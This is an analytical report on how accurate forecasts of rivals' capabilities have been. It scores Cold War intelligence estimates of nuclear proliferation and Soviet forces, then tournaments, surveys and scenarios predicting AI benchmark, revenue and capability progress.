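Miller's study is the most useful of the three here because it gives enough data to calculate all four cells. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* lists the number of forecasts in each direction and the percentage that were correct, though not the cells themselves. In 1957 and 1958, for example, analysts made 11 forecasts that a country would stay away from nuclear weapons, and 63.6% were right, so there were seven correct rejections and four misses. The table applies the same arithmetic to the rest.

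| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 14 | 43 | 57 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Correct rejections | 7 | 92 | 99 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Share of events missed | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Share of "no" forecasts that proved wrong | 36% | 12% | 15% |
| Share of "yes" forecasts that proved wrong | 56% | 16% | 31% |

The reconstruction agrees with Miller's other figures. It gives 156 correct judgements out of 199, or 78%, which fits his "close to 80 percent". It also matches the two Brier scores in his appendix for someone who ignores the evidence and always forecasts the base rate of the period. If a share *p* of the events happen, that person's score is *p*(1 − *p*). The event happened in 18 of the 43 cases from the 1950s and 56 of the 156 from the 1960s, which gives scores of 0.243 and 0.230.

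Overall accuracy rose from 49% to 87% between the two periods, and almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In 32 of 43 judgements, analysts in the 1950s predicted that nuclear weapons would spread, and most of those predictions were wrong. By the 1960s they had largely stopped making this mistake, but they still missed a little under a quarter of real cases, the same share as before. In Miller's regressions, which allow for differences between the countries, false alarms fell by 38 percentage points as a share of all judgements, while misses fell by about one point, well within the margin of error.

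The analysts seem to have become better at telling the two kinds of country apart, because they raised fewer false alarms without missing a larger share of events. If they had only become more reluctant to say "yes", they would have missed more. However, the early miss rate is based on only four misses in 18 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the data would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

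False alarms outnumbered misses 18 to 4 in the 1950s, but in the 1960s there were 13 misses and 8 false alarms. This shift fits Bollfrass's finding that underestimates became the usual error from the 1960s onwards, though 13 to 8 is far below his ratio of ten to one. The shift may also help explain Montgomery's result, since his period includes the 1950s.

Between 12% and 15% of "no" forecasts proved wrong, so a leader could treat a "no" as fairly reliable but not as settled. The appendix gives ten years as the default period for these estimates, so the rate does not apply to a question about next year. Some of the judgements were also about a country's current intentions rather than its future ones.

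Very confident judgements were sometimes wrong too. Miller's data include a probability for each judgement, and of the 36 outcomes given a probability of zero, three (8%) occurred. Outcomes that the estimates treated as certain occurred in only six of 14 cases in the 1950s, but in 29 of 31 in the 1960s. The outcome in these tables seems to be defined differently from the outcome in the four cells, and sometimes it is apparently a country's restraint, so the three failures are not necessarily countries that secretly sought nuclear weapons.

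The 199 judgements also provide less evidence than 199 independent forecasts would. They come from seven documents, each covering many countries, and West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgements each. A wrong assumption about how alliances work would have made several forecasts wrong at once. Miller also had to drop 54 judgements, about a fifth of the total, because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. These vague forecasts gave little warning, but they don't count as misses.

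The choice of historical record makes less difference. When Miller used another scholar's list of which countries had pursued weapons, accuracy fell only from 78% to 75%. He also tested a 1974 estimate, made when countries had more reason to hide their work from inspectors, and found 89% of its judgements correct.

After allowing for other differences, Miller found that judgements about American adversaries were about 25 percentage points less likely to be misses than judgements about countries that were neither allies nor adversaries. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone watching a rival, but only a few countries counted as adversaries, chiefly China and the members of the Warsaw Pact, and several of those appear just once or a few times. The forecasts also concerned whether a country wanted the bomb, whereas predicting a capability jump requires judging how far a rival has come, which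 people may get wrong even when everyone knows the rival is trying.

### Why the estimates improved after 1958

Miller thinks the analysts improved because they learned from their early failures. They improved most on the countries he classes as intelligence targets in 1958, where their Brier score fell from 0.520 to 0.065. A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. After Miller allowed for other differences, accuracy rose by 70 percentage points for the targets and by 14 for the other countries. Many of the corrected errors involved seven countries, including Sweden, Japan and West Germany. At least twice in the 1950s, analysts had wrongly predicted that each of them would seek nuclear weapons.

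His appendix also tests several other explanations for the improvement. Accuracy had already reached 92% in the 1960 estimate, before President Kennedy took office and gave nuclear proliferation more attention than Eisenhower had, and before the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Turnover on the board that supervised the estimates doesn't match the improvement either. Of its 13 members in 1957, eight were on the board in 1958 and eight in 1960, while accuracy rose from 56% to 92%. The Corona spy satellites began flying in 1959, but for nuclear programmes they mostly watched countries such as China, India and Israel, while much of the improvement was in estimates about European allies and Japan. Analysts also didn't protect their record by becoming vaguer, since vague judgements were slightly more common in the 1950s.

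Ruling out these alternatives makes learning more plausible but does not show that it happened. Countries with the worst early estimates had the most room to improve, so some of the gain might have come without any special lesson. The analysts' written reasoning is better evidence. Miller compared the 1960s estimates of West Germany and Japan with later histories and found that the analysts were mostly right for the right reasons. For instance, they understood that West Germany doubted the Americans would defend it, but that fear of the Soviet reaction and opposition at home held it back. However, they gave too much weight to treaties and did not count American opposition as a restraint until 1963.

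Israel is the most important exception for a study of misses. Accuracy on Israel fell after 1958, and in January 1961 an American committee completed a review of why intelligence had been slow to detect the Israeli programme. It recommended more collection, more sharing between agencies and a concerted effort to report on the political motives of possible nuclear states. These recommendations were reasonable, but by Miller's figures the share of events missed was no lower in the 1960s than before.

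### The CIA scores its own estimates

Officials had started to check their own forecasts before Miller's improvement began. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes about 150 "validity studies" that American agencies wrote between 1955 and 1962, covering more than 200 estimates. The Office of National Estimates, the CIA office that drafted most of the judgements, led the work. Its staff checked how well an estimate had held up, usually when they were revising it. The reference list of *Learning to Predict Proliferation* includes their 1960 review of the 1958 estimate of which countries might build nuclear weapons, so the analysts had at least looked at those early errors.

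Most of the studies concluded that the main judgements had been valid. They gave no percentages, and Marchio found no standard rule for deciding what was valid, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. They still provide useful examples. An estimate on Algeria gave a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement with France within 12 months. No settlement came, so the estimate was a clear false alarm. Staff reviewing an estimate on Communist China thought most of its judgements were still holding up but its forecasts of economic growth had been too low.

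The longest study covered more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union, from late 1950 to 1957. Its author, Abbot Smith, thought the large majority of their hundreds of judgements were sound, but he listed three truly serious errors. The analysts had failed to foresee how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death, the uprisings in Eastern Europe in late 1956, and the Soviet move into the Middle East in late 1955. In each case, something changed that the analysts had expected to stay the same.

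A 1961 validity study of the estimates on India noted that some predictions may have been good when the analysts made them and failed only because American policy then changed, perhaps in response to the estimate itself. Some of Miller's 26 false alarms could be of this kind, since American pressure helped keep West Germany from building a bomb. Miller's table counts a warning that led someone to prevent the event the same way as an ordinary overestimate, so the 31% of "yes" forecasts that proved wrong probably overstates how often the analysts misjudged.

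The programme ended around 1962. Sherman Kent, who ran the office, later wrote that he and his colleagues were dismayed at how unconvincing their studies were and relieved when the effort petered out. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith admitted that he usually answered vaguely when people asked how accurate the estimates were. According to Marchio, Smith estimated that someone would have to check about 25,000 judgements. Many were conditional, hedged or hidden in subordinate clauses, and nobody ever learned whether others were right.

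A secret estimate from November 1961, which Garthoff reprints in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, illustrates his point. It said that Soviet field forces would probably have missiles against low-flying aircraft within two or three years, a forecast that anyone with later records can check. It also predicted that in a limited war near the Soviet bloc, Soviet leaders would widen the fighting only if they otherwise faced a grave political setback. No one can check that forecast unless such a war takes place.

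Smith concluded that a complete statistical tally was not worth the trouble, but the CIA kept reviewing its estimates. *1967's Estimative Record* looked back at that year's estimates after five years. Its reviewers faced the familiar difficulty of deciding whether, and how badly, an estimate was wrong if the Soviets deployed a weapon a year earlier or later than forecast. They left out minor judgements and those they could not easily evaluate, and they called their method subjective. Miller's study suggests that Smith was too pessimistic, because Miller got a usable score for a small part of the record by limiting himself to one subject and one kind of claim.

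### Counting Soviet bombers and missiles

A forecast of a rival's strength is a number, so it does not fit neatly into four cells. The best-known error of this sort is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compares the estimates with figures independent researchers compiled after the Cold War. Under Eisenhower, American intelligence described a rapidly growing Soviet missile force when, by those figures, no intercontinental missiles were in service. The first entered service in 1960.

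The error then reversed during the Johnson presidency, when the estimates were well below the number of missiles the Soviets actually had. According to a Wilson Center article on the period, officials began to see the estimates as a problem in the mid-1960s, partly because Soviet forces were growing unexpectedly in both number and capability. This is the closest the Soviet record comes to a missed jump, because there was an earlier series of numbers and the Soviets exceeded what forecasters expected from it. The gap closed in Nixon's first years, but the estimates then became far too high and mostly stayed too high until the end of the Cold War.

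A base rate taken from one decade can be wrong about the direction of later errors as well as their size. Forecasters who had learned only from the missile gap would have wrongly expected more overestimates in the 1960s, and lessons from the Johnson years alone would have misled them in the 1970s.

Latham's data consist of about 300 estimates covering heavy bombers, land-based intercontinental missiles and submarine missiles. Each report gave a figure for the current year and forecasts for later ones. For weapon *i*, a report from year *t* and a target year *t′*, he defines the error as

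*R*(*i*, *t*, *t′*) − *A*(*i*, *t′*)

where *R* is the number in the report and *A* the number the Soviets really had. A positive error is an overestimate. If a report gave several scenarios, he used the one its authors thought most likely, which was nearly always the middle one, and he left out forecasts for years after 1990 because nobody had allowed for the Soviet collapse.

He wanted to know whether analysts told presidents what the presidents already believed. In his model, a president who is sure that the Soviets are a grave threat will think more highly of an intelligence director who reports one. A director who wants to keep his job so has a reason to slant his reports towards the president's view, even if the president wants the truth. The temptation should be greater when nobody is likely to check the report soon.

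To test this, Latham measured how hawkish each president was in two ways. The first uses the positions presidents took on votes in Congress. The second compares their speeches on defence with those of the most liberal and most conservative tenths of Congress. It includes only speeches from before each president had access to secret reports, so the reports could not have shaped them. More hawkish presidents received higher estimates by both measures. An increase of one standard deviation in hawkishness raised the error by about 60 bombers or missiles for each type of weapon. There was also some evidence that longer-range forecasts leaned further towards the president's views.

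The size of that effect is uncertain because the 300 estimates overlap heavily and come from only seven presidencies. Latham therefore treats each presidency as roughly one observation when he calculates his margins of error. The average error under Eisenhower was also far larger than under the other presidents. Another possible explanation is that voters may choose hawkish presidents at times when analysts are more fearful. Latham found the same pattern after allowing for tension between the superpowers and changes of intelligence director, but he accepts that he cannot completely rule this out.

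The finding agrees with other evidence. Montgomery, who studied different countries, thought that American estimates of North Korea "seem to track policy closely". Latham himself says the Defense Intelligence Agency repeatedly underestimated the number of guerrillas in Vietnam while the Johnson administration believed it was winning. In one province, captured documents put the number ten times higher than the agency had. A CIA analyst who pointed this out later found his memo in a folder marked for indefinite hold. The underestimates came from the same temptation that Latham thinks produced overestimates under other presidents.

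Latham's results do not include a miss rate. Calculating one would require choosing a threshold, such as Soviet forces at least 25% larger than forecast, and counting how many estimates met it. The rate would depend on the threshold and on how far ahead the analysts were looking.

### Companies

Companies also estimate how far competitors have come, but they rarely publish these estimates. Outsiders can see that one firm launched a product before another. Without the slower firm's internal forecasts, they cannot tell whether it had given the launch a 10% chance, or had given it a 70% chance and could not respond in time.

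Surveys of executives can fill only part of this gap. Suppose 60 out of 100 executives say they learned of a competitor's latest move only when it reached the market. The true miss rate could be lower than 60%, since some of them may have expected a similar move without knowing the date. Their memories may also have changed once they knew the outcome, and managers who were surprised have a reason to say that nobody could have known. Even if every answer were accurate, the survey would cover only moves that happened, so the 60% could at best estimate the share of actual moves that were missed.

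## Scoring forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasts are easier to score than the old nuclear estimates because many include a deadline and a probability. Since 2019 several organisations have run tournaments and surveys that ask, for example, what the best score on a benchmark will be at the end of a given year. In a large tournament in 2022, forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Errors were smaller in other records, and in some of them forecasters overestimated progress.

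### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, who had proven records of accurate prediction, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

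Three of these questions asked about scores on benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems in mathematics, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to these results:

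| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All eight probabilities are below 50%, so both groups missed every time. The superforecasters had three strong misses, with probabilities under 10%, and the experts had one.

Ordinary misses are weak evidence of poor forecasting on questions like these. Nobody picked these scores in advance as events to forecast, so the event is presumably "a score at least as high as the one that models actually reached". Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will give such an event less than 50% about half the time, and less than 10% about one time in ten, so strong misses are the better test.

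By that test, the experts did not do unusually badly, with one strong miss in four questions, but the superforecasters had three. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 270 attempts. Better language models raised several of these scores at once, so the questions were not independent and the evidence is weaker than those odds. The superforecasters still seem to have given too little probability to fast progress.

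Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, with medians of $4.50 a kilogram for superforecasters and $3.50 for experts against an actual $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, so their low probabilities on AI do not reflect poor forecasting in general.

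Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so the comparison provides little evidence of how accurate the rules or the forecasters would be when capabilities jump.

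### Records without a steady bias

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned Metaculus forecasts on 111 questions about AI, with prizes for accuracy and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023.

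For each question, Prieto found where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. If it fell at the 90th percentile, forecasters had given only a 10% chance to a higher value. If forecasts are unbiased and their ranges are the right width, the true values should be spread evenly over the percentiles from 0 to 100. Across all 69 questions, Prieto could not distinguish the actual spread from an even one.

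The pattern changed once he sorted the questions by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, as they did in the XPT. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly in economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. These errors roughly cancelled out when all the questions were combined.

Prieto doubts that some of these other measures have much to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted new papers over six months, a number that may depend on when conferences take place. Someone watching a rival's models should probably give more weight to the benchmark questions, so the lack of overall bias is not very reassuring.

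Some forecasts predicted far too much progress. More than half of the results that fell below the median forecast were also below the 10th percentile. If the forecasters' ranges had been the right width, only one in five would have been that low. The forecasters had left too little room for slow progress as well as for fast progress. The largest errors did not come from a new paper arriving just before the deadline and changing the answer.

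The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 30% of them scored worse than a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Accuracy was not clearly lower on questions with deadlines about two years away than on those due in under a year, though one might expect it to be, since errors in the random-walk model grow with time. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament mainly covers an earlier period of AI development.

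The annual State of AI Report (2026) provides a record of false alarms. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the following year, which the next edition grades. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The report calls the failures "misses", but they are false alarms in the terms used here.

Between 33% and 52% of these predictions were wrong, depending on how one counts partial successes. The lower figure is close to the 31% of "yes" forecasts that failed in Miller's nuclear data, though the two sets are hardly comparable. The authors grade their own work, attach no probabilities, and deliberately choose events that seem unlikely. They may not have thought each one was more likely than not.

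Many of the failed predictions were wrong about timing. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did by the deadline, but the authors say later events made their verdict out of date. Their record can't show how often they missed events, because they never listed what they expected not to happen.

### Errors in the median and results outside the range

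A forecaster might say that a score will probably be 60%, and almost certainly between 40% and 85%. If the score turns out to be 80%, the forecast is off by 20 points, but the result is within the stated range, so the forecaster had allowed for it. A score of 95% would be outside the range. Scores outside the range show that a forecaster allowed too little for jumps only if they happen more often than the forecaster's probabilities imply.

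A survey of forecasts for 2025 can be used to check both kinds of error. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Most were new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and fewer than half did. The last column of the table gives the share of those ranges that contained the answer.

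| Question | Best known at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
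| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some said only that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these would suggest that their models could carry out serious cyberattacks. The companies were less reluctant to publish than these respondents expected.

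The survey itself may also have contributed to the error. Its organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, so half the error could be due to the outdated figure rather than poor judgement about future progress.

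Despite the error in the median, 70% of the ranges for Cybench contained the result, slightly below the expected 80%. If nearly all the ranges that missed were too low, the result was above the 90th percentile for about 30% of these forecasters, when 10% would be normal. But they were all forecasting the same result, so one unusual year for Cybench could have produced that figure even if their ranges were generally sound.

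Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81%) contained the actual result, almost exactly the share the respondents claimed. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the share for that benchmark may use the older figure. Even so, these forecasters seem to have allowed enough room for fast progress on benchmarks, which the XPT superforecasters did not. This may be partly because the respondents already expected AI to advance quickly and were forecasting only a year ahead.

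The ranges were most clearly too narrow for revenue, where 42% did not contain the result. The survey again gave respondents an old starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even if they had tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic might have done, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8 times in a year.

The survey's yes-or-no questions fit the four cells more easily. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so the median forecasts score two hits and a miss. AI Digest had earlier expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system, so whether that forecast counts as a miss depends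 on how a judge reads the question.

### How one announcement split the forecasts

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and reported a score of about 24% when the previous best was 2%. That score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, a year later.

The leaderboard described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) includes 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after it. Epoch AI found that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points too low, while the median from after it was about 10 points too high. The median of the two groups combined happened to fall within a point of the actual result.

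The timing of a survey can determine whether it records a miss. If this survey had closed in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecasts would have been among the worst underestimates in any of these records. Forecasters who had not seen o3 missed the jump, and many who had seen it expected similar gains to continue.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has also been surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. From 20 November to 20 December that year, it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years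 earlier than the median expert had expected.

A reader's comment under the post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 points, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that AI had solved. The forecasters' error was still large, since they had expected the best model of 2026 to solve about two.

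Forecasters also disagree a great deal, which the median does not show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Some members of a panel can foresee a jump that its median misses, but a government consulting the panel beforehand would not know which members to believe.

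*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of time horizons from a later survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes time horizons for software tasks. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

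On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast and covered most of the growth the other two groups had expected by December. The experts had forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run pace. With Mythos, the published horizon doubled in under three weeks. The experts' forecast could still be right if progress slows sharply after that, so it does not yet count as a miss.

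On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate that AI models would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a value between about 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five hours for the previous leader. Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she expected more than 100 hours by December, far above her original range.

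Probably no one will be able to score that forecast. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A rival could make a real jump at this level that the test doesn't clearly detect, or appear to make one by happening to solve two or three more of the long tasks.

Cotra had also chosen ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August. AI had clearly managed two of the five tasks given about an 80% chance: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel.

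Among the less likely tasks, the only one AI systems might have been able to do was write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. They had settled more than a dozen open questions, but when Cotra posted about this on X, several people doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write the paper. AI systems were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

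A calibrated forecaster would expect four of the first five tasks and one of the second five to happen by the end of December. Cotra's count was already close to that with more than four months left. She estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Two AI models did much of the grading, and she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. Her record so far suggests that she somewhat underestimated the pace of progress, but without the series of strong misses seen in the XPT.

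In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but still underestimated it, as had his own forecasts from March 2025. Company leaders were the main exception, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd considers this only a little too optimistic, but a threefold error could matter a good deal to someone planning around a short lead.

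### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. The project scores the scenario by comparing the actual speed of progress with the predicted speed, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation, then $300 billion, would reach $500 billion in June 2025. It reached that figure by October, taking about six months instead of about two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

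*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that AI progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, though results varied widely between predictions. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

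The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, one year of the scenario's developments would take 16 months. The staff also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario rather than a set of probabilities, so an event that happens later than it does in the scenario is not necessarily a false alarm. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had put his median date for a superhuman coder at 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. He had allowed for factors the model might have left out, and now thinks his later date looks more accurate.

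The scenario was less accurate about the gaps between competitors. It placed the leading company three to nine months ahead of the others, while the February 2026 review put the gap between the top American companies at two months or less. The scenario did better on China, whose best models it placed about six months behind, although the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

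*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted that AI would reach human level by 2027 and that open-source models would fade. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and only one, the prediction about open-source models, as clearly wrong. People who expect very fast progress can still underestimate how well the leader's rivals will keep up.

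Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are harder to judge because it hasn't arrived yet. Cotra's 2020 *Bio Anchors* report put it around the 2050s, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls that about twenty years too late. But that judgment compares her forecast with newer ones, which also keep changing. The AI Futures Project's staff moved their dates later during 2025. Then, in about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

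### The direction and size of the errors

The table leaves out these long-range forecasts. "Too slow" means that forecasters expected less progress than occurred, and "too fast" that they expected more.

| Record | Direction | Size of the error | Was the result within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, four AI results | Too slow | Gave the results 9.7% on average | Below 10% in three of four cases |
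| XPT experts, same results | Too slow | Gave the results 24.6% on average | Below 10% in one of four cases |
| Metaculus tournament, 69 questions | Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on computing power and papers | No clear bias overall | Results below the median were often below the 10th percentile |
| State of AI Report, 69 predictions | Too fast | 33% failed and 19% partly succeeded | No ranges |
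| 2025 survey, five benchmarks | Mixed, mostly close | From 20 points too low to 7 too high | 81% of the 80% ranges held |
| 2025 survey, revenue | Too slow | Result was 1.9 times the median | 58% of the 80% ranges held |
| 2025 expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro | Too slow | At least 19 points, or about three problems | Unknown |
| Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 | Too slow so far | Milestones 30% to 50% early | Still open |
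| *AI 2027* | Too fast | Reality at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace | No ranges |

Forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks more often than they overestimate it, and usually by a larger margin. It is less certain that they also allowed too little for jumps. The XPT superforecasters clearly seem to have done so, but the respondents to the 2025 survey did not. The two groups differed in their views, their deadlines and the years they were forecasting, and any of these could explain the contrast.

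Nearly all these questions concern the best result by any developer, so a forecaster could be well calibrated on them and still fail to predict which rival will achieve it. If three companies each have an independent 20% chance of reaching a certain score by December, the chance that at least one does is about 49%, but even an accurate forecaster would have given whichever company succeeds only a 20% chance.

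The best score overall is also likely to rise more smoothly than any single company's, because one developer may improve while another does not. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was a large step for the company but left o1 in the lead, so it would not have changed the answer to a question about the world's best score.

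## Checking reported surprises from individual AI developers

Forecasting questions about the world's best score don't specify which developer achieves it, but most news of a sudden advance concerns a single company. Each report can be checked in the same way, by looking at what people had forecast or measured beforehand, what the developer released, what independent testers found, and whether the first verdict still held months later.

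### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* describes R1 as more cost-effective than similar American models, so investors may have been reacting to the model's price as much as to its abilities.

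The closest thing to an earlier forecast is an estimate from late 2022, when some experts put American technology three years or more ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). They were describing the lead at that time, not predicting what a Chinese company would release in January 2025. If they meant that China would need three years to match the American models of 2022, they were wrong, but the evidence against them predates R1. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a Chinese model must have matched it by about May 2024, when few people were paying attention.

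R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 136.9 to 141.2. That score fell between those of OpenAI's o1-mini and full o1, which were 130 and 34 days old when R1 was released. R1's lag was therefore about four months measured from o1-mini, the last American leader it had passed, or about one month measured from o1, the leader it had not yet caught. The smallest gap in Epoch AI's record is also four months, so R1 was about as close to the frontier as any Chinese model in that record.

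Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The index rates R1 higher than the ECI does, but the two results don't really conflict, because R1's interval on the ECI slightly overlaps o1's.

In hindsight, R1 seems to have mattered less than the reaction to it suggested. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) stated that no one had used R1 for economically valuable work. This is probably an exaggeration, since CAISI also found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

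### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro. By the company's own figures it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Its results show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
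| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
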